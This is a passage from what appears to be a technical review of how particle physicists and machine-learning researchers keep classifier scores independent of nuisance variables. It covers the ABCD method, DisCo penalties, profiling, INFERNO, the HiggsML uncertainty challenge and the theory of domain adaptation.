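CMS scaled the simulated W mass with the Higgs mass, keeping the real ratio of 0.64. A real Higgs boson, at 125 GeV, is too light to produce two W bosons of 80 GeV, so one of them has to be much lighter than usual. If the simulated W mass had stayed at 80 GeV, both W bosons would have been lighter than usual in decays of the lightest simulated Higgs bosons, and neither would have been in decays of the heaviest. CMS found that these differences made the tagger's performance vary with jet mass and worsened it for the real Higgs boson.

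At the same signal efficiency, ParT let through as little as a tenth of the ordinary jets and an eighth of the top-quark jets that DeepAK8-MD did. It also distorted the background's mass spectrum less, as measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. CMS credits the simpler training, which avoids competing objectives, but ParT also has a different architecture, a larger training set, and 2.3 million parameters to the older network's 500,000. Training the same transformer on the same jets with and without a penalty would be a cleaner test.

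Some dependence on mass remains. For cuts that keep 5, 1 and 0.5 per cent of ordinary jets, the mass spectra mostly agreed with the original within statistical uncertainties, with signs of disagreement in the tails. The search for pairs of Higgs bosons that uses ParT combines ParT's scores with other variables and keeps about 0.01 per cent of the background or less. This selection is far tighter than those cuts, so the spectra give little information about it.

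The method performed worse for a Higgs-like particle of 250 GeV, the edge of the training range, and a search for heavier particles kept only about a third of the share of signal that it kept inside the range. Training on a sample spread over many masses can therefore replace a penalty where a simulator can produce the signal at every mass of interest, but it does not help with a nuisance variable that the simulator cannot vary.

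### The ABCD method

A bump hunt requires a signal that forms a narrow peak. Where there is no such peak, physicists often count events instead and predict the background with the ABCD method. They choose two variables that each separate signal from background and place a cut on both, which divides the events into four regions. The signal should fall mostly in region A, above both cuts. If the two variables are independent among background events, the ratio of events above the first cut to events below it is the same on either side of the second cut. Therefore N_A/N_C = N_B/N_D, and

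N_A = N_B · N_C / N_D.

The other three regions thus predict the background in A without simulation. The table gives two made-up cases with 10,000 background events, in which each cut keeps 10 per cent of the events.

| Region | First score | Second score | Events, independent scores | Events, slightly correlated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | 100 | 120 |
| B | High | Low | 900 | 880 |
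| C | Low | High | 900 | 880 |
| D | Low | Low | 8,100 | 8,120 |
| Prediction for A | | | 100 | 95 |

In the last column, the correlation between passing one cut and passing the other is only 0.02, but the ABCD method predicts 95 background events when there are 120. The 25 extra events would look like an excess of about 2.3 standard deviations, although no signal is present. At the same correlation, tighter cuts make the relative error worse. If each cut kept 1 per cent, the true background would be more than three times the prediction. A bump hunt can tolerate a score that varies smoothly with mass, but the ABCD method cannot tolerate even a smooth dependence between its two variables.

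Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2020), in *ABCDisCo*, point out a second source of error, signal that leaks into the other regions. Write δ for the ratio of signal to background in a region. Physicists usually check that δ is small in B, C and D. But the prediction is too high by a fraction of about δ_B + δ_C − δ_D, and the excess in A is only δ_A, so what matters is the ratio

r = (δ_B + δ_C − δ_D) / δ_A.

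Suppose region A holds 1,000 background and 100 signal events, and region B's signal is 4 per cent of its background. The predicted background in A is then 1,040 events, and the excess shrinks from 100 events to 60. Kasieczka and colleagues calculate that the p-value rises from 0.0015 to 0.03. This kind of leak hides real signals instead of creating false ones. Kasieczka and colleagues also repeated an ATLAS search for squarks, hypothetical partners of the quarks, on simulated events and found r between 40 and 80 per cent. Better classifiers reduce the leak, so the two variables should be good at separating signal from background as well as independent of each other.

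### Training two scores to be independent

Analysts usually choose the two variables by hand. Kasieczka and colleagues learned them instead, in two versions. Single DisCo applies the DisCo loss to one network and a fixed variable, such as the jet mass. Double DisCo trains two networks, f and g, together with the loss

L = L_class(f) + L_class(g) + λ dCor²(f, g), with the last term computed on background events only.

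The nuisance variable for each network is thus the other network's score. Without the penalty, both networks would learn the same best classifier.

In a test on jets from top quarks, Double DisCo rejected more background than Single DisCo and leaked less signal. One of its networks had learned the jet mass, while the other relied more on whether the jet had three prongs. In the squark search, Double DisCo rejected about as much background as Single DisCo, with far less leakage. Both versions improved on the variables that ATLAS had chosen by hand. Values of λ above 200 tended to destabilise the top-quark training. Double DisCo also needed a second distance-correlation term there, computed only on background events in the upper half of both scores. Without it, the prediction was less stable at tight cuts, which depend on a few extreme events.

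Distance correlation is a weak guard against the errors that matter here. For two pass-or-fail outcomes, its square equals the square of the ordinary correlation, which is about 0.0005 in the last column of the table. The prediction is nevertheless wrong by a fifth. *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) therefore adds a term for the error itself, which physicists call nonclosure:

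L_closure = ( (N_A N_D − N_B N_C) / (N_A N_D + N_B N_C) )².

In the same example, this term is 0.013, about 26 times the squared distance correlation. CMS named the method ABCDisCoTEC, short for ABCDisCo "training enhanced with closure".

Counts change in jumps as events cross a boundary, so they have no useful gradient. CMS replaces each yes-or-no count with a smooth weight. An event's contribution to region A is

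1 / [ (1 + e^(−a(S₁ − b₁))) (1 + e^(−a(S₂ − b₂))) ],

where S₁ and S₂ are its scores, b₁ and b₂ are the cuts, and a sets the sharpness. With CMS's value of a = 100, an event 0.01 above one cut and far above the other counts as 0.73 of an event, and one 0.05 above counts as 0.99. A much smaller a blurs the regions together. A much larger one makes the prediction accurate only at the cuts used in training. CMS also draws new cuts at random for each minibatch, so that the prediction holds across the plane.

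CMS tested the method on a search for top squarks that decay to top quarks and gluons. Ordinary top-quark pairs with extra jets look very similar, and errors in simulating them had limited an earlier search. The researchers trained many networks with the distance-correlation term, the closure term or both. Using both gave the lowest average nonclosure and the highest expected significance. Large errors were more common with distance correlation alone. With closure alone, a few cuts did as well as the combination, but the average error was higher.

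Both penalties can also fall to near zero without producing useful scores. When they were too strong in this search, events gathered in the four corners of the plane, and the scores no longer separated signal from background well. This happened when either penalty exceeded about 10 per cent of the classification loss. When CMS applied the distance correlation to background events only, as Double DisCo does, very few background events scored above 0.5 on either network, and the two scores were clearly correlated for those few. Including signal events in the penalty prevented this, although the ABCD method does not require the scores to be independent for signal events.

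### Limits in place of weights

Tuning several penalty weights at once is slow and can miss some of the achievable trade-offs between accuracy and independence. CMS therefore also trained with the modified differential method of multipliers, which minimises the classification loss subject to an upper limit on each penalty. Each penalty has a multiplier that works like a weight but changes during training. Gradient descent updates the network while gradient ascent updates the multipliers, so a multiplier grows as long as its penalty exceeds the limit. A quadratic term damps the oscillations that these opposing updates can cause.

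The two approaches performed similarly because weights could reach most of the frontier in this search. But CMS needed about 1,000 trainings to settle on a model with weights, compared with about 10 with limits. Results with limits also varied less between random starting points.

A limit has a clearer meaning than a weight, though not an exact one. CMS reports that a limit of 0.1 on the closure term gave an average nonclosure of 10 per cent, but by the formula for that term, a value of 0.1 would allow the prediction to fall short by almost half. Analysts should therefore measure the nonclosure after training rather than infer it from the limit.

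### Adding mass to the ABCD plane

*Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, August 2026) combines the ABCD method with a search for a peak. It looks for a heavy particle, the Z′, that decays to "dark" quarks. These would produce jets in which some particles escape undetected and others are electrons, muons or tau leptons. The search variable is the transverse mass, which combines the two leading jets with the missing momentum and peaks near the mass of the Z′.

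CMS applied the ABCD formula separately in each bin of transverse mass, because a single count in region A would not show where a peak lies. It trained two networks under four constraints. Three limit the distance correlation between the two scores and between each score and the transverse mass, and the fourth limits the closure term.

The method needs the two scores to be independent within each mass bin, which these limits do not quite guarantee. The three variables can be independent in pairs without meeting this condition. For example, if each score is independently high or low with equal probability, and the mass is high exactly when the two scores agree, then every pair is independent, but in the high-mass bin one score determines the other, and regions B and C are empty. The closure term does not rule this out either if it pools all masses. CMS chose the cuts partly by comparing the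 predicted mass spectrum with the simulated one bin by bin, which would expose such a pattern.

On simulated background, the distance correlation between the two scores was between 0.001 and 0.005. For signals with all lepton types, the cuts removed about 95 per cent of the background left by earlier selections and kept about 55 per cent of a benchmark signal.

CMS then tested the prediction on real collisions in which the two jets lay farther apart in angle along the beam, where it expected little signal. The total background differed from the prediction by at most 10 per cent in the search for all types of lepton and 15 per cent in the search for tau leptons. CMS included these differences as uncertainties. The final fit allowed for signal in all four regions to account for leakage. CMS found no excess and excluded Z′ masses up to 4.7 TeV in the first scenario and from 1.8 to 3.5 TeV in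 the second, for the assumed strengths of the Z′ interactions.

### When the scores stay correlated

ATLAS used a different approach in *Search for emerging jets in pp collisions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025). Emerging jets would contain particles that travel some millimetres or more before decaying into ordinary ones, so visible tracks would appear away from the collision point. ATLAS selected events with at least two jets and analysed the data in two ways.

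One analysis used the ABCD method with two simple variables. For heavy pairs of jets, these were the fractions of each jet's momentum carried by tracks from the collision point. For lighter pairs, they were the numbers of smaller jets inside each jet.

The other analysis scored each jet with a transformer and selected events in which two or more jets scored above 0.98. The scores of the two leading jets were unsuitable as ABCD variables because they are correlated. The transformer misclassifies ordinary jets as signal more often when their momentum is low, and the momenta of two jets in the same event are related.

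ATLAS measured the mistag rate, the probability that an ordinary jet scores above 0.98, in events with fewer than two jets above that score. It measured the rate in bins of momentum and track share, then used it to calculate each event's probability of having two or more tags. For an event with two jets, this is the product of their mistag rates.

An example shows why the bins matter. Suppose that in a sample of a million events, half have two high-momentum jets, each with a mistag rate of 0.1 per cent, and half have two low-momentum jets, each with a rate of 0.5 per cent. The expected number of events with two tags is 0.5 from the first half and 12.5 from the second, 13 in all. The ABCD formula in effect uses the average rate of 0.3 per cent for every jet, which gives 9. Binning replaces the assumption that the two scores are independent with the weaker assumption that they are independent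 once momentum and track share are known.

A drawback of the weaker assumption was that ATLAS had to choose which variables to hold fixed. Other reasonable choices changed the predicted background by up to 61 per cent for heavy pairs and 23 per cent for light ones.

| Analysis | Mass of the jet pair | Predicted background | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple variables, ABCD | Above 1 TeV | 7.5 ± 1.6 | 8 |
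| Simple variables, ABCD | Below 1 TeV | 17.4 ± 7.2 | 10 |
| Transformer, mistag rates | Above 1 TeV | 4.5 ± 2.8 | 3 |
| Transformer, mistag rates | Below 1 TeV | 31.8 ± 7.5 | 24 |

The uncertainties in the table are statistical and systematic combined. Neither analysis found an excess, and the transformer gave stronger limits despite the large uncertainty for heavy pairs. For particles that typically travel 10 millimetres, the transformer analysis excluded Z′ masses up to 2,550 GeV, compared with 2,150 GeV for the analysis with the simple variables. A search can therefore use a powerful classifier without decorrelating it if the analysts know which variables carry the correlation and can measure the error rate as a function of them.

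### Correcting the score before a bump hunt

In the optimal-transport correction of Chakravarti and colleagues, a score z at mass m becomes

T_m(z) = F⁻¹( F(z | m) ),

where F(z | m) is the fraction of background events of mass m that score below z, and F is the same fraction among all background events. Suppose that a jet scores 0.9, higher than 60 per cent of background jets with its mass, and that 60 per cent of all background jets score below 0.3. Its corrected score is 0.3. Of all maps that make the score independent of mass and keep its overall distribution, this one changes the scores least, in mean squared distance.

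A partial correction takes a weighted average of the original and corrected scores. On simulated W jets, weakening the correction reduced independence much faster than it improved background rejection, so the full correction seems the better choice for a bump hunt. The usual measure of independence, 1/JSD, shifted with even slight changes to the mass bins, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

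Their main contribution is a test of the whole search, not just the classifier. They drew 500 samples of 20,000 events each, with 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent signal. For each sample they selected the high-scoring events, fitted a smooth background curve to the masses outside the signal region, and tested for an excess inside that region at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

With the uncorrected score, the false-alarm rate fell to nearly zero, and the test became less able to find real signals as the cut tightened. The fitted curve was flexible enough to include the false peak created by sculpting, which prevented false discoveries, but it also absorbed part of any real peak. With the corrected score, the false-alarm rate stayed near 5 per cent and tighter cuts made the test more powerful.

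A second experiment imitated an inaccurate background model by training the classifier and the correction on background events with three jets from b quarks, then applying them to background events with four. The signal was a new particle of 400 GeV that decays to two Higgs bosons and then to four b quarks. The correction still prevented sculpting, and the test's false-alarm rate stayed below the nominal level. However, the corrected score no longer made the test more powerful, and the uncorrected score made it weaker. Chakravarti and colleagues conclude that their procedure is robust to moderate errors in the background model, which holds for the false-alarm rate but not for the gain in power from using a classifier.

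### What simulation can and cannot check

Simulated events are labeled, so physicists can count the true background in region A, compare it with the prediction and repeat this for any pair of cuts. This is a good test of whether training succeeded, but it cannot show that the two scores are independent in real background. A simulator that models extra jets incorrectly, for example, may also be wrong about how they affect the two scores together. Physicists cannot repeat the check in region A of the real data, because an excess there could be either a signal or a failed prediction.

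Analysts can test the method in the neighbouring regions. In its top-squark search, CMS split region D into four smaller regions and used three of them to predict the fourth. It then moved the boundaries towards region A in steps, stopping when the expected signal reached 5 per cent of the events in the predicted region. It repeated the test with regions B and D combined, and with C and D combined. The nonclosure in data agreed well with that in simulation, and CMS assigned an uncertainty of 3 to 15 per cent to the background. For top squarks with masses between 300 and 450 GeV, the expected limits were about twice as strong as those of the earlier search.

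The last step to region A still depends on simulation, in which nonclosure changed only slowly across the plane. This check could miss an error confined to events with high values of both scores, where distance correlation is also least sensitive.

Small samples also limit the checks. In the emerging-jets search, ATLAS tested the ABCD method in three regions next to the signal region. The method predicted 43 ± 5, 26 ± 4 and 160 ± 14 events, and ATLAS observed 49, 34 and 182. Each difference is about one standard deviation once the counting noise in the observed number is included, and ATLAS added an uncertainty to cover it. But all three counts exceeded the prediction, as they would if the variables had a slight positive correlation. ATLAS tested the mistag rates on jets with scores between 0.90 and 0.98. For heavy pairs, the rates predicted 29 ± 16 events, and ATLAS observed 31. A count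 of 20 or 40 would also have agreed, so the test could not have revealed an error of a third.

The signal is also difficult to check, because real data contain no clean sample of it. For ParT, CMS could not collect enough four-pronged jets from a known process, so it measured how the radiation inside jets from real W bosons differs from simulation and applied the difference to each prong of a simulated Higgs jet. The resulting corrections to the tagger's signal efficiency were mostly between 0.9 and 1.0, with uncertainties of 7 to 23 per cent. For three-pronged jets from top quarks, the corrections slightly improved the agreement between simulation and real data, which was already acceptable. The corrections do not address ParT's independence from mass, which CMS assessed on simulated background jets.

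## Removing a systematic uncertainty or modelling it

A detector's energy scale, unlike a jet's mass, has a single unknown value for the whole data set. An error in it affects all events in the same way, so it doesn't average out as the data grow. Physicists call the resulting uncertainty systematic.

### The argument for a pivot

Louppe and colleagues argue that training should make the classifier's score a pivot, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the nuisance parameter Z. Z is unknown when the classifier is used, and if the score depends on Z, the expected number of events above a cut does too, which adds to the uncertainty of the measurement.

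Z is unknown for a single event, but a whole data set can constrain it. Suppose a calibration gives the energy scale to within 1 per cent, and the data include 10,000 decays of a particle of known mass. If the reconstructed masses average 90 GeV with a spread of 9 GeV, the average is accurate to 0.09 GeV, which determines the scale to within 0.1 per cent.

Dorigo and de Castro Manzano (2020), in *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics*, show where this information enters the mathematics. Let θ be the fraction of signal events, p_s and p_b the signal and background densities, and r their ratio p_s/p_b. The probability of the data is

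Π p_b(xᵢ | z) · Π [θ r(xᵢ, z) + 1 − θ].

The first product doesn't depend on θ but does vary with z, so background events alone carry information about the nuisance. An ordinary classifier estimates only the ratio r, so it omits this information.

*Machine Learning* (2025), a review for particle physicists, notes that penalties typically reduce the dependence on the nuisance variable Z without eliminating it. Analysts still have to work out how the remaining dependence affects the result.

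### Profiling

The main alternative is to fit Z together with the quantity of interest. Let μ be the signal strength, the true number of signal events divided by the number that theory predicts. Profiling takes each candidate value of μ and finds the z that best explains the data:

PL(μ) = max over z of p(data | μ, z).

The 68 per cent interval for μ contains the values for which −2 ln PL(μ) is within 1 of its minimum. If a calibration has already measured z, the likelihood includes its result as an extra factor. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts profiling with marginalisation, which averages the likelihood over z using a prior distribution.

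*Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* (2026) points out that, in large samples, the distribution of the profile likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the nuisance parameters. A test based on this ratio can therefore be pivotal even if the score of each event is not.

A Gaussian example shows when a dependent score gives the better measurement. Suppose a pivotal classifier yields an estimate of μ with a standard deviation of 1. A sharper classifier yields b = μ + z + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a calibration has measured z to be 0 ± τ. Profiling z gives

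min over z of [(b − μ − z)²/0.3² + z²/τ²] = (b − μ)²/(0.3² + τ²),

so the uncertainty on μ is √(0.09 + τ²). With τ = 0.4 it is 0.5, half that of the pivot. With τ = 2 it is 2.02, about twice that of the pivot. The dependent classifier is better whenever τ is below about 0.95.

Dependence on Z also does little harm if changing z affects the data differently from adding signal. Suppose an analysis sorts events into three bins by score, with 100 events expected in each, and nothing outside the data constrains z. The table gives the uncertainty on μ after profiling.

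| Classifier | Signal events in low, middle and high bins | Change when z rises by 1 | Uncertainty on μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, z moves events between the lower bins | 0, 0, 20 | +10, −10, 0 | 0.50 |
| Dependent, z moves events into the high bin | 0, 0, 20 | −10, 0, +10 | 0.71 |
| Pivotal, with poorer separation | 5, 5, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 |

In the first row, the fit can distinguish a change in z from a change in signal, so not knowing z doesn't increase the uncertainty. In the second row it does, but the uncertainty would still be 0.71 if z moved 30 events instead of 10, because only the pattern of the change matters. The pivot does better if z adds events only to the high bin, as the signal does. The fit then can't separate the two, and its result depends entirely on outside knowledge of z.

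An analysis that only counts events above a cut is sensitive to uncertainty in the background. Suppose there are 100 signal events and 2,500 background events, and a cut keeps 80 per cent of the signal and 20 per cent of the background. The significance is approximately S/√(B + σ²), where S and B are the signal and background counts and σ is the uncertainty on B. If the background is known exactly, the cut raises the significance from 2.0 to 3.6. If the surviving background is uncertain by 10 per cent, the significance after the cut is only 1.5. The adversary's gain in the pileup experiment came from a counting search of this kind.

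### Classifiers that take the unknown parameter as an input

The simplest way to prepare a classifier for an unknown Z is to train it on simulated events with many values of Z, without telling it which value produced each event. The result is a compromise between the best classifiers for each value. *Machine Learning* points out that this data augmentation doesn't produce a pivot and has no setting to trade accuracy for independence. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano describe a comparison on simulated Higgs decays in which adversarial training did only slightly better than this method.

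A parametrised classifier receives z as an extra input. In training, the simulator supplies the true value of z. During the fit, the analyst evaluates the classifier on all events at each z that the fit considers, so each event's score changes with z. This takes more computation, and the analyst can no longer store a single score per event.

*Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) compared this approach with ordinary training, data augmentation and an adversary. In the first test, signal events scatter around the point (cos z, sin z) and background events around the opposite point (−cos z, −sin z), with a standard deviation of 0.7 in each coordinate and an unknown angle z between 0 and 90 degrees. An ordinary classifier trained at 45 degrees had an area under the curve of 0.978 on data at 45 degrees but 0.924 at 90 degrees. The parametrised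 classifier, given the correct z, reached 0.978 on both.

Ghosh and colleagues note that a classifier exactly independent of z would be useless here. The fraction of signal that a cut keeps varies so smoothly with the angle that, if it is constant over a quarter of the circle, it must be constant over the whole circle. The background at angle z has the same distribution as the signal at z + 180 degrees, so the cut keeps the same fraction of background as of signal.

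The classifiers are best compared by the uncertainty on μ after profiling z. At 45 degrees, the ordinary and parametrised classifiers gave the best possible precision, and the other two were somewhat less precise. At 90 degrees, only the parametrised classifier kept its precision. No setting of the adversary gave good precision at both angles.

The second test used simulated decays of the Higgs boson into two tau leptons, with the energy scale of the taus as z. A 10 per cent change in this scale alters the number of events above the energy threshold by about 14 per cent. The parametrised classifier was trained on 24 values of the scale, from 0.7 to 1.4. On data generated at scales of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, it measured μ about as precisely as a classifier trained at the true value.

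The comparison had only one nuisance parameter, and Ghosh and colleagues did little tuning of the adversary beyond its weight in the Gaussian example. They also used the same simulated events to build the fit and in place of observed data, because the data set was too small to split further.

### Training for the precision of the measurement

Classifiers are trained to predict labels correctly, but the aim of a measurement is a small uncertainty on μ. In *INFERNO*, de Castro and Dorigo (2018) train a network to minimise that uncertainty directly. They argue that a pivotal classifier, as in Louppe and colleagues' approach, may be optimal for neither classification nor the final measurement.

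INFERNO works as follows. The network assigns each simulated event to a bin, with a smooth approximation so that gradients exist. The expected counts in the bins define a probability for the data as a function of μ and the nuisance parameters. The second derivatives of its negative logarithm form the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the data determine each parameter. The inverse of this matrix gives the expected variance of μ with the nuisances profiled, and this variance is the loss. For one nuisance parameter it is

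1/(I_μμ − I_μz²/I_zz),

the formula behind the three-bin table above. I_μμ and I_zz measure how strongly the bins respond to μ and to z, and I_μz measures how much the two responses overlap. Training therefore reduces dependence on z only where it resembles a change in signal. If a calibration constrains z, its information is added to I_zz, which makes the overlap less harmful.

The method requires the effect of each parameter on the simulated events to be differentiable. It also computes the loss at one assumed set of parameter values, so the network may be less suitable if the true values are far from these. *Application of Inferno to a Top Pair Cross Section Measurement* (2023) applied the method to CMS's public data, and *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) developed related training methods.

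### When the uncertainty is a comparison of two simulators

All of these methods assume that Z is a real quantity with a true value, but many theoretical uncertainties don't correspond to such a quantity. Nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that reach the detector, so simulators use approximate models. Physicists often run two simulators, such as Pythia and Herwig, and treat the difference between their predictions as the uncertainty.

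Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, tested the effect of training a classifier to ignore that difference. They trained one network to recognise W jets simulated with Pythia, and another on jets from both simulators, with an adversary trained to identify which simulator a jet came from. They then tested both on jets from a third simulator, Sherpa, which neither network had been trained on.

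At a cut that kept 10 per cent of W jets, the background rejection in Pythia and Herwig differed by about 40 per cent for the ordinary network and about 20 per cent for the adversarial one. But the difference between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both networks. An analyst with only Pythia and Herwig would have reported about half the uncertainty for the adversarial network, although it was no more reliable and rejected less background.

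Their second example concerned the factorisation scale, an arbitrary setting in approximate calculations. Physicists vary it from half to twice its usual value to estimate the error from omitted terms. Ghosh and Nachman used the simplest approximation to train a network to separate single top quarks from a background with W bosons, then tested it on single top quarks simulated with a more exact calculation. Adversarial training cut the effect of varying the scale by at least half but also halved the background rejection. The gap between the two calculations stayed the same or grew.

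In both cases, the variation was the analyst's only evidence about the size of the error, and training removed the variation without removing the error. Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because a fourth model could differ in another way. Ghosh and Nachman extend the warning to other methods that build uncertainties into training. Profiling is also vulnerable, because even the best-fitting mixture of Pythia and Herwig may not match reality.

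A better remedy is to represent the theoretical uncertainty by parameters that have true but unknown values. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes identifying the independent sources of error in a calculation and giving each its own parameter, which also determines how the errors in different predictions are correlated. *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of αs from Drell-Yan* (2025) argues that scale variations can't supply these correlations, so they can't reliably show how errors in the shape of a spectrum affect the quantity measured from it.

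### The HiggsML uncertainty challenge

Most of these methods were tested on their own data, which makes them hard to compare. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in which all entrants had to estimate μ for Higgs decays to two tau leptons and give a 68.27 per cent confidence interval. They had 280 million simulated events and a program that could shift six nuisance parameters. Three of these distort the measured energies, and the other three change the amount of background.

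In the version described in *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties* (Benato, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), about 966 Higgs events are expected among 946,000 background events. The total background is uncertain by 0.1 per cent, or about 946 events, which is almost as large as the signal.

The score rewarded narrow intervals but heavily penalised them if they contained the true μ too often or, especially, too rarely. The final ranking used 1,000 trials of 100 simulated experiments. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) reports a tie for first place between two entries that scored −0.576 and −0.582 (higher is better), which was too close to rank reliably. The third entry scored −2.16.

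None of the three used an adversary or an independence penalty, although the organisers had suggested an adversary as one possible approach.

| Entry | Treatment of the nuisance parameters |
|---|---|
| HEPHY (Vienna), joint first | Networks learn how each parameter changes the probability of an event, and the fit profiles all six |
| Ibrahim Elsharkawy (Illinois), joint first | A classifier uses features that change little with the parameters, and the fit includes two energy scales |
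| Yota Hashizume (Kyoto), third | Decision trees estimate the parameters from the whole data set, and further models predict the interval for μ |

The HEPHY entry follows the modelling approach most fully. One classifier separates the Higgs signal from three kinds of background at the standard parameter values. Further networks learn how the density of each kind of event changes with the three energy parameters, including their squares and products, and simple formulas describe how the amounts of background change. Together these give the ratio of the data's probability at any μ and z to that at the standard values, so the fit keeps the information in the background events. Regions with little signal help to fix the nuisance parameters. HEPHY estimates that its interval is 20 per cent narrower than a conventional analysis with binned scores would give.

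Elsharkawy's entry comes closest to a pivot. *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation* (2025) describes its main component, a model that learns the distribution of one class while being penalised for giving high probability to the other. The resulting features shifted little when the energy scales changed, but the training didn't force them to be independent of those scales, and the analysis still fitted the scales afterwards. The two winners performed about equally well but their results weren't closely correlated, so the organisers conclude that a better method probably exists.

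The competition favours modelling over removal in one respect, because a program could reproduce every distortion exactly. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues acknowledge that the competition doesn't cover unexpected errors, so its results give no evidence about uncertainties like the difference between Pythia and Herwig. Three entries also can't show that a well-tuned pivot would have lost.

A later method for the same data combines profiling with training for a more stable score. He, Krause and Wang (2025), in *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties*, trained a network on 100 random settings of the nuisance parameters in each pass through the data. They call this a decorrelation technique, though it is closer to data augmentation than to an independence penalty. They then profiled the nuisance parameters and report that, in many simulated experiments,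 the intervals were competitive in width and in how often they contained the true μ.

Modelling becomes computationally demanding as the number of nuisance parameters grows, and a real analysis can have hundreds. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* describes one way to handle this, by training separate networks for parameters or groups of parameters with nearly independent effects. *Profiling systematic uncertainties in Simulation-Based Inference with Factorizable Normalizing Flows* (2026) instead fits the main result first, freezes it, and then trains one network to learn how that result changes across all values of the nuisance parameters. This avoids repeating the full fit at each value.

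## Adapting to a new domain

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the nuisance variable Z is the domain, which is either source or target. The training data are labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target, where the model will be used. For example, someone who wants to classify financial news may have labelled product reviews but only unlabelled news articles. This differs from training on simulated physics data, where a simulator can produce labelled events at many values of an unknown energy scale.

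### Aligning two sets of representations

The usual approach splits the network into a map g, which turns an input X into a representation g(X), and a classifier h, which turns the representation into a label. Training minimises

L_pred(source) + λ · D(g(X) on the source, g(X) on the target).

The first term needs labels, so it uses only source examples, while D uses examples from both domains because it needs no labels. The hope is that if the representations have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that works on the source will also work on the target.

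Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) measure D with Ganin and Lempitsky's domain adversary and gradient reversal layer. Other methods use the squared MMD between the two sets of representations, and a simpler one, CORAL, compares their covariances. All three aim to make the representation marginally independent of the domain. A penalty on the predicted label alone would be much weaker, because a yes-or-no classifier could satisfy it by answering "yes" equally often in both domains, even if its answers were wrong.

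### The Ben-David bound

The theoretical case for alignment rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a later version of it. With e_S(h) and e_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target, it is

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + d(S, T) + e*.

We can estimate e_S(h) from labelled source data. The term d(S, T) is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the model family, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Estimating it requires no labels. The last term, e*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve, and measuring it requires target labels.

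To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves e*. If h is wrong about a target example, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most d(S, T). Whenever they disagree on a source example, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 0.02, d(S, T) is 0.05 and e* is 0.03, the target error is at most 0.10.

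DANN reduces the first two terms directly, because d is small when no adversary in the family can tell the domains apart. Its users had to assume that e* was small and would stay small. But because h takes only g(X) as input, the relevant e* is the one for classifiers that work from the representation. Johansson and colleagues prove that this e* can't be lower than the original, and training may raise it without any visible sign.

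### A perfect alignment that fails

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built an example in which e* rises as far as it can. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain, so e* = 0. Now apply the map

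g(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 if x > 0.

Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so any measure of the distance between them is zero. The table shows what happens to the labels.

| g(x) | Source input | Source label | Target input | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |

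At every value of g(x) the two labels are opposite, so any answer is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Let w(r) be 1 where a classifier is wrong about the source and 0 elsewhere. It is then wrong about the target where 1 − w(r) = 1, and

e_S + e_T = ∫ w(r) dr + ∫ (1 − w(r)) dr = 1,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong. The Ben-David bound still holds, but only because e* has gone from 0 to 1.

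A different map, with g(x) = x + 1 on the source and 2 − x on the target, would have worked. Both domains again become uniform between 0 and 1, but now the label is 1 above ½ in both, so a single threshold makes no errors. This map has the same source loss and penalty as the previous one, so we can't use unlabelled target data to choose between them.

Johansson and colleagues give a similar example in which the map discards the feature that determines the label. Inputs are points in a square centred on (0, 0), and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source points lie in the upper left and lower right quadrants, and target points in the other two. Suppose the representation may keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly, since the upper source points are all on the left and the lower ones are all on the right.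 If training keeps the horizontal coordinate, the classifier learns to predict 1 on the left and is wrong on every target point. The rule that links inputs to labels is the same in both domains, an assumption known as covariate shift, but the assumption fails once the representation drops the vertical coordinate.

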